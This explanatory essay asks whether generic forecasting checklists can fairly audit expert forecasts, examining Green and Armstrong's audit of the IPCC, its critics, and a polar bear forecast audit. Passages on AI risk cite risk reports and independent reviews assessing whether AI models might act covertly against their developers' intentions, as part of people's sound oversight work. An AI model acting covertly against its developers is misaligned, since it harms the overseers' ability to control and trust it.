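# Can generic methodology checklists fairly audit expert forecasts of AI risk?

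## What is a methodology audit, and what would make one fair?

A methodology audit is a review that judges a forecast by how the forecasters made it rather than whether it came true. Such reviews exist because many important forecasts can't be checked against the outcome until it is too late to help anyone. A government that plans its sea walls around a temperature forecast for 2050 has to decide now how far to trust it. The same holds for forecasts of an event that can happen only once, such as the arrival of a machine that can do any job a person can do. The auditor usually works from a checklist of forecasting principles, which are general rules, such as "keep methods simple", that should apply across subjects. In the best-known case, the forecasting researchers Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Global Warming*, scored a report of the UN climate panel against such a checklist and counted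 violations of 72 of the 89 principles they could rate.

Waiting to see whether a forecast comes true teaches less than one might hope. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review of old forecasts by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found little to learn from. A proper experiment takes at least ten years to give a result, and many past forecasts are too vague to score. For example, a 1964 forecast predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would have counted. Forecasters also seldom said how confident they were. In most cases there is no simple rival forecast to compare with, so a correct forecast may only have been an easy one.

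A single event is a poor test of a probability forecast. The usual way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the true chance of some disaster is 10%. If it doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 10% scores 0.01, and a rival who said 1% scores 0.0001. The rival gets the better score nine times out of ten despite being off by a factor of ten. It takes many forecasts to expose that kind of error, and if humans went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

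### Outcome, process and substance

An auditor can examine a forecast's outcome, process or substance. Auditing the outcome means comparing what happened with what the forecasters predicted. The process includes how they chose a method, whether they tested it, and how they combined different views and expressed their uncertainty. The substance is the data, causal assumptions and code behind the forecast. Auditing it requires checking the inputs, such as whether an assumed growth rate is plausible, and rerunning the calculation.

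*Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong, 2001) lists four steps that together cover all of this: testing assumptions, testing data and methods, replicating outputs and assessing outputs. A checklist audit is narrower. Green and Armstrong define it by four tasks. Auditors examine all elements of the forecasting process and pick principles that evidence supports (or that are self-evident and not contradicted by evidence). They then rate the process against each principle, preferably with more than one independent rater, and disclose the audit.

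A generic checklist assesses process, mostly through what the forecasters wrote down. Some of the 140 principles on Green and Armstrong's list do concern substance, such as "Ensure that the information is valid" and "Use all important variables". But the rater has to know already which variables are important for the temperature of the atmosphere or the speed of AI research. A rater who doesn't know can only check whether the document has a passage on the subject. A team can choose its method openly, publish every file and test everything the checklist covers, and still assume a growth rate that any domain expert (someone who knows the subject being forecast) would find absurd. Teams of domain experts also sometimes get the substance right without ever having heard of the checklist.

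### Some terms

The other terms are easiest to fix with one dull example. Suppose a city used 10 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025.

- A forecast is a statement about a value or event that nobody yet knows: "the city will use 12 in 2035."
- A conditional forecast states what follows if certain assumptions hold: "if the city bans gas boilers by 2030, it will use 14."
- A benchmark forecast is a simple forecast that a more elaborate method must beat to show its worth. The commonest is the no-change forecast: "the city will use 10 in 2035, as it did in 2025."
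- An out-of-sample test tries a model on data that played no part in building or tuning it: fit the model to the years 1990 to 2015, then score it on 2016 to 2025.
- A backcast runs the model from a past date to see whether it reproduces what then happened: start it in 1990 and compare its curve with the meter readings since.

If the city uses 13, the forecast of 12 misses by 1 and the no-change forecast misses by 3, so the elaborate method improved on assuming no change. The no-change forecast would be closer if the city used 10.5.

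Conditional forecasts need more care. If the city never bans gas boilers, the figure of 14 is neither right nor wrong, because it hasn't been tested. To test the model anyway, an auditor has to run it with the policy the city did adopt. OTexts' *Scenario forecasting*, a page from a forecasting textbook, notes that each forecast in a set of scenarios may have a low probability of occurring. An auditor who scores every scenario as a plain prediction will wrongly count many of them as failures.

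Backcasts and out-of-sample tests are also easy to confuse. A modeller who looked at the meter readings for 1990 to 2025 while tuning the model can make the backcast fit them, and then the fit proves rather little. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020) describe this as one of the faulty assumptions behind the fashion for sophisticated methods: forecasters took it that the model with the best fit to the available data would also forecast best beyond them. The remedy is to hold some data back. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* compares four simple methods this way, first on the data that fitted them and then on a later stretch, which each method had to forecast from the earlier data alone. (Green and Armstrong use "back-casting" for something else again, in which an auditor reverses the order of the years without telling the forecasters.)

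### What fairness requires

The first requirement is inter-rater reliability, which means that two people who audit the same forecast independently give the same item the same score more often than they would by chance. Two raters who each mark 80% of the items as violations would match on 68% of them by chance alone (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2). The standard correction, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible. If the raters actually match on 70% of the items, kappa is (0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.06 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Similar average scores don't show that raters agree, because two raters can disagree on every item and still have the same average.

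Medical researchers have thought about this for longer than forecasters have. *Assessing risk of bias in included studies* (Higgins, Altman and Sterne, 2017) sets out how reviewers for Cochrane, a network that compiles evidence from clinical trials, should judge the trials they include. At least two people must make each assessment independently, and they must decide beforehand how to resolve disagreements. Ideally the team has both domain experts and methodologists, who study how people should make forecasts or run studies, whatever the subject. The domain experts may have already made up their minds, but there is some evidence that they rate more consistently than people without their knowledge.

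The checklist also needs predictive validity, meaning that forecasts with higher scores should generally be closer to the truth. Without it, a low score shows that the forecasters broke some rules but doesn't help the reader decide whether to believe them. The forecasts that most need an audit have unknown outcomes, so the evidence for a checklist has to come from elsewhere, such as sales forecasts, and the auditor has to argue that it carries over. Armstrong himself writes that one should ideally evaluate a method in the situation where people will use it. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty in medicine, where nobody can know the true extent of bias in a given trial, so nobody can fully validate a tool for detecting it.

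They also tell reviewers emphatically not to add the items up into a summary score, because any total gives each item a weight that is hard to justify. A count of violations weights every item equally, so on Green and Armstrong's list a missing cost-benefit analysis counts as much as a failure to test the model on fresh data.

A fair audit should also be neutral, meaning that equally good work scores equally whatever it concludes. One could test this by giving raters the same account of a method twice, once with the conclusion that AI will match human abilities by 2030 and once with the conclusion that it won't before 2100, and comparing the scores. Hiding the conclusion from raters is a simpler precaution, though Higgins and colleagues report mixed evidence for hiding the details of medical trials. One study found that blinded raters gave lower and more consistent scores, but others found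 little benefit. Blinding may also be impossible when the work is famous, and any climate or AI forecast worth auditing probably is.

An audit's rules can be biased, as well as its raters. If a principle calls for conservative forecasts under uncertainty, anyone who forecasts a large change loses points, however careful the work. That penalty is fair if cautious forecasts are more accurate, but otherwise the auditor has decided the dispute by choosing the checklist. So judging whether the rule is neutral requires some evidence of how accurate cautious forecasts are in the field under dispute.

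The last requirement is that the experts can respond to the audit. An auditor from outside the field will miss things, such as a test that the forecasters described in a different chapter, or a good reason why some rule doesn't apply. But the experts' answers need checking too. Higgins and colleagues cite a survey of 104 people who had run trials, in which 43% said that their data analysts had not known which patients got which treatment. Only 3% of the matching articles reported this, and Higgins and colleagues think the 43% figure is unlikely to be true. They advise asking open questions ("describe all measures used") instead of questions that invite a yes.

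A right to respond to an audit is also different from a right to control its verdict. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic, the AI company under review, veto publication or redact any part. By their account, the company redacted nothing, and its comments led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions. That is more reassuring about this review than about its terms. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more even arrangement, in which opposing schools of thought stake their reputations on bets they negotiate over the issues that divide them. Both sides accept the terms before either knows the outcome.

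### "Poorly documented", "poorly made" and "wrong"

Whether a forecast is well documented, whether it is well made and whether it is accurate are separate questions, though auditors often confuse them. Suppose an analyst publishes a two-page note, without data, forecasting that the city will use 12 terawatt-hours of electricity. The forecast is poorly documented, but it is well made if the analyst's files hold years of out-of-sample tests. If a colleague guesses 12 over dinner and records in detail how the guess was made, that forecast is well documented but poorly made, and the city may still use exactly 12. If an aluminium smelter opens in 2034 and the city uses 16, both forecasts are wrong by the same amount.

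Higgins and colleagues draw the same distinctions for trials. They criticize many older scales for giving credit when researchers reported a step, whether or not they had carried it out properly. They also separate flaws in a trial's method from bias in its result. A flawed trial may still give an unbiased result, and there may be a serious risk of bias even in a trial run to the highest standards, because it is sometimes impossible to keep patients from knowing which treatment they are getting.

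In a recent AI case, one reviewer reached different verdicts on the same document. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that put the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development at "very low". Anthropic had based part of its case on a survey about use of the model, and the documentation was at fault because the summary of the survey counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also saw faults in how the assessment was made. It thought that the survey was too small and too coarse to show much, and that the argument overlooked the chance of AI greatly speeding up research before automating it fully. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because evidence that had come in since the model's release, including METR's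 own tests, indicated that the model couldn't do the research in question.

Finding that a forecast was poorly made removes a reason to believe it, so the reader has to rely on whatever other evidence there is. But the finding doesn't support the opposite forecast. Showing that the analyst guessed 12 over dinner is no evidence that the city will use 8.

### The AI claims at issue

Experts on AI make at least three sorts of claim that an outsider might want to audit, and some give a checklist more to assess than others. One is the AI timeline, a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Timelines look the most like ordinary forecasts. An auditor can eventually check them against what happened, if the forecaster defined the ability well enough, and can often compare them with a simple extrapolation of past progress.

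Estimates of catastrophe, such as "a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction this century", have no earlier cases to serve as a benchmark, and a single outcome can't establish whether the probability was accurate. An auditor can instead examine the reasoning behind the estimate and the forecaster's record on other questions.

Companies' statements that a model's risk is low are the most awkward fit for a generic checklist. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own, against their developers' intentions, in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case on the same danger into eight numbered claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.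 Risk reports like these are arguments about systems that already exist. They have no data series, so an auditor can't test them by holding back the last ten years, and a year without a catastrophe would be likely whether the risk was one in a thousand or one in twenty. Much of the evidence is also private. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), the company shared an unpublished version of the report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

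## What did forecasting researchers find when they audited the UN climate panel?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), set up by two UN bodies, assesses climate research for governments. Its fourth assessment, in 2007, forecast a large rise in average world temperature over the rest of the century. Kesten Green of Monash University and J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School, neither of them a climate scientist, asked whether those forecasts were a good basis for policy. They concluded that the panel had ignored most of what forecasting researchers know, and that claims of future warming "have no more credence than saying that it will get colder". Their first conclusion was better supported than their second.

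### Where the 140 principles came from

In the mid-1990s a group of forecasting researchers set out to summarize everything useful their field had learned as rules of the form "in these conditions, do this". Armstrong edited the resulting handbook, *Principles of Forecasting* (2001), which 40 experts wrote and 123 others reviewed. The summarizing alone took four years. One chapter, Armstrong's *Standards and Practices for Forecasting*, lists 139 principles, with the conditions in which each applies and the strength of the evidence for it. By 2007 there were 140. Armstrong offered the chapter's checklist as a way to improve a forecasting process and to avoid legal liability for poor forecasts.

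The evidence behind the list is uneven. Green and Armstrong say that 31 of the 140 principles (22%) have strong empirical support. Others have some support, or are based on common sense or received wisdom, which the compilers accepted if no evidence contradicted it. Much of the research also comes from business and economics. For example, Green and Armstrong support the rule that uncertain forecasts should be conservative by citing a comparison of methods for forecasting annual sales. A reader of RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, checked the backgrounds of the handbook's authors and reviewers and found that most were from business schools, some were psychologists or mathematicians, and none were from the physical sciences.

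### Choosing what to audit

Green and Armstrong first surveyed experts to find out which forecasts of global temperature they trusted. They wrote to 240 people, 70% of them IPCC authors or reviewers. The rest included campaigners, economists and sceptics from a Wikipedia list. The questionnaire asked which scientific article was the source of the most credible forecasts for the rest of the century. About one in five people (51) sent useful replies. Of these, 42 named a credible source, which for 30 of them was the IPCC report (the abstract gives 31). Eight respondents sent references to support the view that no credible forecasts existed. The low response rate matters little here, because hardly anyone would dispute that the IPCC report was the one to examine.

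Green and Armstrong audited Chapter 8 of the 1,056-page report, which evaluates the climate models, because they thought it had the most useful information on how the panel made its forecasts. The temperature forecasts themselves are in Chapter 10. Chapter 8 was also a summary of research, with 788 references. If it didn't mention some practice, the raters had to decide whether the modellers had neglected it or the chapter's writers had just left it out.

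They also addressed the objection that the IPCC makes "projections", not forecasts. They replied that a projection is a conditional forecast, and that the chapter used "forecast" and its derivatives 37 times and "predict" and its derivatives 90 times. Their reply seems right, and governments do use the projections as forecasts.

### An hour of rating

Green and Armstrong each spent many hours reading the chapter before they discussed it. Then, in May 2007, each rated it alone with a program called the Forecasting Audit Software. The rating took each of them about an hour, or 26 seconds per principle. They explain that they had both helped develop the program and that other people would probably need much longer.

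That familiarity made the raters quick, but it also meant that both had a stake in the checklist, although they were independent of each other. No climate scientist took part in the rating. Green and Armstrong put out general calls for other experts to run their own audits and asked a few people directly, but nobody had done one by the time they published.

The scale ran from −2, for failure to comply with a principle, to +2, for a procedure consistent with it. The two men's average scores were −1.37 and −1.35. They then compared their ratings item by item and discussed the differences. Sometimes they averaged the two scores, rounding toward zero, and sometimes they decided there was too little information to rate the item. They posted the final ratings online. The paper doesn't report how often they agreed on individual items before the discussion, and that can't be worked out from their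 averages.

### What the count adds up to

| | Principles | Share of the 127 relevant |
|---|---|---|
| On the checklist | 140 | |
| Judged relevant | 127 | 100% |
| Too little information to rate | 38 | 30% |
| Rated | 89 | 70% |
| – clear violations | 60 | 47% |
| – apparent violations | 12 | 9% |
| – no violation | 17 | 13% |

"Apparent" violations are those where one or both auditors had doubts, or where they didn't agree that the violation was clear. The 72 violations are 81% of the principles the auditors rated and 57% of the 127 they thought relevant. If all 38 unrated principles were violations, the share of relevant principles violated would be 110 out of 127, or 87%. If none were, it would stay at 57%. The 81% figure is a good estimate for all 127 only if the unrated principles are much like the rated ones.

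The 38 items include "Use all important variables", "Match the model to the underlying phenomena" and "Rely on theory and domain expertise when specifying directions of relationships". Climate models should do best on these items, because they are simulations built largely from the equations of physics. Green and Armstrong themselves quote the physicist Freeman Dyson, a critic of the models, who granted that they solve the equations of fluid dynamics and describe the motions of air and ocean very well. He thought they did very poorly on clouds, dust, chemistry and biology. His comments provide at least some information on whether the modellers relied on theory.

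The auditors were more willing to look outside the chapter for faults. They scored "Make sure forecasts are independent of politics" as a clear violation, citing an article by David Henderson, a former chief economist at the OECD, who argued that officials with policy aims direct the IPCC's work. Henderson may have been right, but raters who use outside evidence to find violations should also look for outside evidence of compliance.

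The total also counts some omissions more than once. "Keep forecasting methods simple" and "Select simple methods unless empirical evidence calls for a more complex approach" count as two violations, while "Compare track records of various forecasting methods", "Examine the value of alternative forecasting methods", "Compare reasonable methods" and "Compare forecasts generated by different methods" count as four. Some other items, such as "Test the client's understanding of the methods", make most sense for a consultant with a paying customer.

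In a later guest post, *Scientific Forecasts, Not Scenarios, For Climate Policy*, Armstrong wrote that the IPCC's procedures had violated 72 of 89 "relevant" principles. The audit had found 127 relevant, so his figure left out the 38 unknowns. He then asked whether readers would board a plane after overhearing that the pilot had violated 80% of the pre-flight safety checklist. But a pre-flight check is done on the aircraft itself, by someone who knows that type of aircraft, while Green and Armstrong had checked a chapter about the IPCC's forecasts.

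### The four principles that they thought indispensable

Besides totaling the violations, Green and Armstrong singled out four principles strongly supported by evidence and argued that no process that breaks them can produce valid forecasts. They had listed all four as clearly violated.

"Consider whether the events or series can be forecasted" means asking whether any method could beat a simple one, such as the no-change forecast. The auditors thought global temperature was so uncertain that no change was the right benchmark, and that trying to improve on it might well increase the error. One of their reasons was the chapter's language, from which they listed words and phrases such as "unknown", "unclear" and "not fully understood". It is odd to hold this language against a scientific review, since authors who hid their doubts would have used less of it.

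Their other reasons were claims about the climate. They cited the geologist Robert Carter for the view that surface temperatures had not risen since 1998, and the astrophysicist Willie Soon for the view that warming raises carbon dioxide levels rather than the reverse. Both men had commented on drafts of the paper, as had Kevin Trenberth, a lead author of another chapter of the IPCC report. So the rating of this supposedly generic item depended on a dispute within climate science. The two raters, who came from outside the field, had to decide whom to believe and mostly sided with the dissenters.

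The principle "Keep forecasting methods simple" rests on research showing that complex models tend to forecast badly when the relationships between variables are uncertain, the data contain errors and the causes are themselves hard to forecast. The auditors thought climate met all of those conditions. They cited a climate study of El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific, in which one simple statistical model beat eleven complex ones at forecasts for the next three months, though all of the models did poorly beyond that. But a forecast of El Niño next season depends on how the ocean's present state develops, while a climate forecast for 2100 depends mostly on how the climate responds to a large, sustained change in greenhouse gases. A model may be bad at one of those tasks and adequate at the other.

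The principle "Do not use fit to develop the model" exists because a close match to past data does not guarantee accurate forecasts. The chapter did mention how well models reproduced historical data after some adjustment. But Green and Armstrong write that it was "not clear" to them how far the modellers had based their models on sound data or tested them against it. It is hard to see why they rated this a *clear* violation instead of a 39th item with too little information to rate.

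"Use out-of-sample (ex ante) error measures" is the most important of the four principles. Green and Armstrong found no evidence in the chapter on whether the models' long-term forecasts, when made in advance, were more accurate than those of other methods. They suggested a test in which forecasters would hold back the later years of the record, forecast one year ahead, then two, and so on up to perhaps twenty, then move the starting point and repeat. The organizers could disguise the years so that nobody could cheat from memory. If the models were no more accurate than the no-change forecast over twenty years, there would be no reason to expect them to be more accurate over a hundred. Any forecaster should want to pass such a test, regardless of the merits of the other 139 principles.

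### From "violated principles" to "no more credence"

Even if the audit was right about every item, its conclusion about warming and cooling depends on several further claims. Green and Armstrong argue that climate models are "mathematical ways for the experts to express their opinions", and that expert opinions have no value as forecasts in complex and uncertain situations unless the experts follow forecasting principles. They also say they could find no other scientific forecast of global temperature. If all of this is true, nobody has a useful forecast, and a prediction of warming is no better than a prediction of cooling.

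The auditors' case depends mostly on the claim that the models are only opinions. They argued that if the models rested on the laws of physics alone, they would all give the same answer, and they don't. This does show that the modellers made choices, some of them educated guesses, but models can differ about the amount of warming and still agree on its direction. The IPCC's 1990 report had a range from roughly 2°C to 5°C over the coming century, according to dana1981 (2012), in *Nate Silver's Climate Chapter and What We Can Learn From It*, a post on a website that defends mainstream climate science. A range that wide is a good reason to distrust any single figure, but all of it lies above zero. Green and Armstrong had a better point when they noted that small changes to a model's settings can produce cooling, and that modellers often throw such runs out as "obviously wrong". If the modellers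 had no good grounds for doing so, the agreement on warming would be weaker evidence, but the auditors didn't examine those grounds.

The evidence that expert opinion is worthless came mainly from politics and economics. Green and Armstrong relied on Philip Tetlock's study of 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends. Their more than 82,000 forecasts were hardly better than those of non-experts and compared badly with simple rules. But pundits have no law like the conservation of energy to work with, even when they understand a country well. The dispute is over whether Tetlock's result extends to people who calculate how a gas traps heat.

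Even if the climate models were worthless, it wouldn't follow that warming and cooling are equally likely. When we update on evidence, we multiply the prior odds of a claim by how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a reader knows that carbon dioxide traps heat and that its level is rising, and therefore thinks warming is four times as likely as cooling. Suppose also that the models multiply those odds by ten, to forty to one. An audit that persuades the reader to ignore the models removes that multiplier and returns the odds to four to one. To get to one to one, the auditor would also have to show that the physics of greenhouse gases gives no reason to expect warming, which no item on a list of forecasting procedures could do.

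Near the end of the paper, Green and Armstrong write that by recommending the no-change forecast they mean only that they aren't convinced anyone knows enough to make useful long-term forecasts, not that the climate won't change. That is a reasonable position for an outsider, and much weaker than the last sentence of their abstract. Armstrong makes a stronger claim in a later post, writing that without scientific forecasts to support it, "the global warming alarm is a false alarm and should be ignored".

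The 2007 paper also did not apply the same audit to the no-change forecast. Armstrong wrote in The Washington Times in 2013 that the procedures he and two colleagues had used to forecast no trend had violated only minor principles, but he was judging his own work.

### Gavin Schmidt's reply

Green and Armstrong presented their paper at a forecasting conference in New York in late June 2007. Within weeks, before the journal had published the final version, the NASA climate modeller Gavin Schmidt replied in *Green and Armstrong's scientific forecast* (2007). He granted that most of the 140 principles were common sense and that climate scientists might have something to learn from forecasting research, but he thought the audit was "amateur blundering".

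Schmidt's most serious objection concerned out-of-sample tests. Green and Armstrong had proposed holding back part of the temperature record, as one would when testing a sales model. Schmidt answered that climate models don't use past temperature changes to make their projections, so there was nothing to hold back. Modellers tune mainly to the present-day climate, so testing on fresh data means running the model on a different climate or on a change in climate. He noted that modellers had already done this for the last ice age, the warm period in the middle of the present interglacial and an abrupt event about 8,200 years ago. They had also forecast the effects of the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines. Enough time had also passed to compare the early projections of his NASA colleague James Hansen with measured temperatures.

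These tests differ in strength. Pinatubo is the cleanest because the modellers made their predictions before anyone knew the answer, but a volcano cools the planet for only a few years and the dispute was about century-long forecasts. The ice age test lacks that advantage, because researchers already had estimates of how cold it was when they ran their models. The auditors' complaint was also narrower than Schmidt made it sound. They had written that Chapter 8 lacked evidence on the accuracy of long-term forecasts *relative to other methods*. Schmidt addressed this by asserting that IPCC projections had already beaten a no-change forecast, but he gave no figures in the post. He did show that the auditors had misunderstood what the models take as input, and so had proposed a test that suits another kind of model.

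Schmidt made the rest of his case as a parody. He invented six "principles of cross-disciplinary acceptance" and scored Green and Armstrong on the same scale from −2 to +2. He gave them −2 on five of the principles, for assuming they knew a field after reading one review of it, not talking to the people in it, lacking humility, allying themselves with people who reject climate science for political reasons, and publishing in *Energy & Environment*, a journal he considered disreputable. The sixth principle was that one may ignore the others if one only wants publicity for a book, and on that they scored +2. Schmidt gave the average as −1.66, but it is −1.33 (one gets −1.66 by counting the +2 as zero). The error doesn't affect his point that an average to two decimal places can make personal judgements look like a measurement.

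One of the six charges was unfair. Schmidt wrote that the auditors appeared to have talked to nobody in the world's twenty or so climate modelling groups. But they had sent their survey to a great many IPCC authors, and an appendix to the paper marks who replied. Four of Chapter 8's thirteen authors did, including David Randall, the first-named. This makes the audit look more diligent but also more frustrating, because the only question the auditors report asking them was which article had the most credible forecasts. Asking Randall how his colleagues tested their models might have settled several of the 38 unknowns, and perhaps a few of the violations.

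Schmidt ended by summarizing the auditors' position as "If our publications are not cited, climate sensitivity is zero." (Climate sensitivity is the warming that follows from a doubling of carbon dioxide.) This is a caricature, but whether the panel cited the auditors' work does not determine how much carbon dioxide warms the planet.

### The charge of insularity

The most careful defence of the auditors came from Vipul Naik, who didn't share their conclusion. *The insularity critique of climate science* (Naik, 2014) asked whether climate scientists had failed to consult other fields whose expertise they needed. It covered forecasting, statistics (where the main example was the "hockey stick" graph of past temperatures), software engineering, and the publishing of data and code. Naik thought that many of the criticisms were broadly correct, and that much of academia had the same faults.

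Green and Armstrong had gathered some evidence of insularity. Judging by the titles, none of the 788 references in Chapter 8 dealt with forecasting methodology. In Chapter 9, 17 of the 535 looked as if they might, but none of the 17 referred to the scientific literature on forecasting. This is good evidence that climate scientists didn't read forecasting journals, but weaker evidence that they didn't do what the journals recommend, because another field may do the same things under other names. For example, Green and Armstrong list "Using stable water isotopes to evaluate basin-scale simulations of surface water budgets" among the irrelevant titles, but a modeller would recognise it as a paper about checking a simulation against independent data.

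Naik thought the principles were a reasonable starting point, and that anyone making a major forecast should at least explain any major departure from them. The IPCC's authors hadn't done so. Naik also found Chapter 8 less clear about forecasting than papers that evaluate forecasts in weather, economics and business, and so concluded that Green and Armstrong had probably missed some tests but that the modellers were partly to blame for describing them badly. Schmidt's reply to the audit also drew Naik's criticism, because it seemed "downright careless" and showed insularity by dismissing the outsiders without engaging with the principles.

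Readers who commented on the essay found weak spots on both sides. One asked how the auditors could have known that "Assess face validity" had been violated, and whether they had just expected a paragraph with that title. Another, drnickbone, said the auditors hadn't rated any of the research papers that the chapter summarized, or even a random sample of them. drnickbone also found it "really bizarre" that a low score for the IPCC should make a no-change forecast more credible. Naik answered that a first look from outside is limited when the insiders won't engage with it. That is a fair excuse for a rough audit, but its conclusion should then be cautious.

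Armstrong had also said that nobody had ever got a complex model to work for a problem with many variables and much uncertainty. A reader offered the simulation of computer chips as a counterexample. Others replied that chip makers design the thing they simulate, can run controlled experiments and get quick feedback, and that digital circuits stop small errors from compounding. These replies are more useful than Armstrong's rule because they can help us judge when a complex model can work. By those standards the atmosphere is hard to model, although we understand its physics far better than we understand how an economy works.

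Naik reported scathing criticism of leaked climate code. A commenter then mentioned that volunteers had rewritten NASA's global temperature program, which the agency had released itself, in a modern language. They found some bugs, but their results were nearly identical to the original ones. This is reassuring about NASA's program, but it isn't evidence about the leaked code, which is a different program.

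Nate Silver interviewed Armstrong for *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) and used his objections as a frame for judging climate forecasts. As Silver summarized them, the objections were that agreement among forecasters doesn't show accuracy, that the climate is too complex to forecast, and that the forecasts don't allow for enough uncertainty. On complexity, Silver argued that how complex a model should be depends on how strong the theory is and how good and plentiful the data are. Armstrong's rule about complexity comes from economics, where the theory is weak and the data are poor. Silver thought the cause of global warming, by contrast, was well understood.

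Silver based his verdict on what Armstrong had told him: "I actually try not to learn a lot about climate change." Armstrong added that he was "a forecasting guy", according to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2012), a review of Silver's book. This attitude can be defended, since an auditor who learns the subject from the experts may absorb their blind spots. Silver advised equal wariness of forecasters who think the science is unimportant to their job and scientists who think forecasting is unimportant to theirs. Michael Mann, a climate scientist who disliked much of Silver's chapter, complained in HuffPost that one can't apply simple ideas about prediction from economics to other fields without a solid grounding in those fields. He credited Silver with at least hinting at this when he discussed Armstrong.

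### An earlier audit

Green and Armstrong found one previous review of climate forecasting that used research on forecasting methods, and it has received far less attention than theirs. In *Expert Judgment and Climate Forecasting* (1985), Stewart and Glantz examined a study for which the US National Defense University had asked a panel of experts in the 1970s what the climate would be like in 2000. The study's most likely forecast was a climate like that of the previous thirty years. A report to President Carter included the forecast, and the State Department sent more than 5,000 copies of the report to other governments.

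The study's organizers had mailed a questionnaire to 28 people. They showed each expert a graph of past temperatures and asked them to extend the line to 2000 three times: once with a 1 in 10 chance that the actual path would be lower, once with even odds of higher or lower, and once with a 1 in 10 chance that it would be higher. Nineteen people answered this question. The organizers turned each person's lines into a probability distribution, then averaged the distributions, weighting each by the person's expertise.

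Stewart and Glantz, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, went through the study one decision at a time, without a numbered checklist. For each decision, they asked what psychological research had found and which way the error would push the result. People who draw a line from the end of a graph tend to stay too close to where they started. The graph's scale covered only one degree, which discouraged extreme answers. The organizers joined each expert's three points with straight lines, which cut off the unlikely outcomes at either end. Averaging a panel that included believers in both strong cooling and strong warming produced a mild forecast that many of its members didn't hold. Stewart and Glantz listed eleven features of the method. They couldn't tell the direction of the error for four of them and thought the expertise weights had little effect. The other six made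 the result look more certain than it should have, and the averaging also pulled it toward no change.

Because the critics had worked out which way the study's flaws skewed its forecast, they could usefully tell policymakers that large changes in temperature might be more likely than the study implied. The total of 72 violations doesn't show which way a forecast is skewed. The 1978 expert panel that the critics audited had more or less forecast no change, so their audit of method counted against the same conclusion that Green and Armstrong would later recommend on grounds of method.

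Stewart and Glantz criticized the organizers' ignorance of the research as severely as Green and Armstrong criticized the IPCC's, and they insisted that a study of this kind needs a specialist in judgement just as a physics study needs a physicist. They were more careful about what they could know. They wrote that there is no "cookbook" for expert forecasts because the best method depends on the experts and the problem. They asked scientists at their own centre and elsewhere to comment on a draft. They offered no rival forecast, and they declined to guess how overconfident the panel had been because guessing would be overconfident too. They couldn't calculate the size of the bias because the study's report didn't give the individual answers, and one of its organizers told them that the raw data no longer existed.

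## Why did polar bear scientists reject the same checklist?

In 2007 the US government was deciding whether to list the polar bear as threatened, meaning at risk of becoming endangered in the foreseeable future. Polar bear numbers had grown after governments tightened hunting rules, so the case for listing depended on forecasts. The bears hunt seals from sea ice, and the ice was shrinking. The US Geological Survey (USGS) produced nine reports to inform the decision, and the Secretary of the Interior listed the species in May 2008. Green and Armstrong, with the astrophysicist Willie Soon, scored two of the reports against the checklist they had used on the climate panel. The polar bear scientists replied in the same journal that every claim in the audit was mistaken or misleading. They overstated their case, but their complaint about the checklist's wording was a good one.

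### Two ways to forecast polar bears

The first of the two reports, by Steven Amstrup, Bruce Marcot and David Douglas, covered the whole world. They built a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of causes and effects that gives each effect a probability for every combination of its causes. For example, a network might put the chance of a shrinking population at 70% if the ice retreats and seals become scarce, but at 20% if only the ice retreats. One polar bear expert supplied the judgements. The team fed in sea-ice forecasts from climate models and got probabilities for five population outcomes (larger, same as now, smaller, rare or extinct) in each of four Arctic regions.

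In the published version, *A Bayesian Network Modeling Approach to Forecasting the 21st Century Worldwide Status*, Amstrup, Marcot and Douglas (2008) projected that by mid-century polar bears would vanish from two regions that held about two-thirds of them. A simpler model in the original report had put the worldwide loss by 2050 at 17%. The auditors saw no clear link between the network's probabilities and the two-thirds figure. The link is that about two-thirds of the bears lived in regions where extinction was the most likely outcome, but that share isn't the expected loss. If both regions had a 60% chance of losing all their bears and a 40% chance of losing none, the expected loss would be 40% of the world's bears, not 67%.

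The other report, by Christine Hunter, Hal Caswell and four colleagues, covered one population in the Southern Beaufort Sea, off Alaska and Canada. Field workers there catch, mark and release bears and record which ones they catch again, and statisticians use these records to estimate how many bears survive each year. Hunter's team put survival and birth rates into a model of the bear's life cycle and linked the rates to the number of ice-free days. They took future ice conditions from ten climate models. *Polar Bear-Climate Connection Supported by New Study* (2009), a statement from Caswell's employer, Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, puts the number of simulations at about 10,000.

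### The audit

Armstrong, Green and Soon (2008), in *Polar Bear Population Forecasts*, reported these ratings:

| | World report | Beaufort report |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant principles | 116 | 105 |
| Clear violations | 41 (35%) | 61 (58%) |
| Apparent violations | 32 (28%) | 19 (18%) |
| Too little information to rate | 26 (22%) | 15 (14%) |
| Properly applied | 17 (15%) | 10 (10%) |

Across the two reports, 46% of the ratings were clear violations and 23% were apparent violations. The auditors concluded that the forecasts were "unscientific and inconsequential to decision makers".

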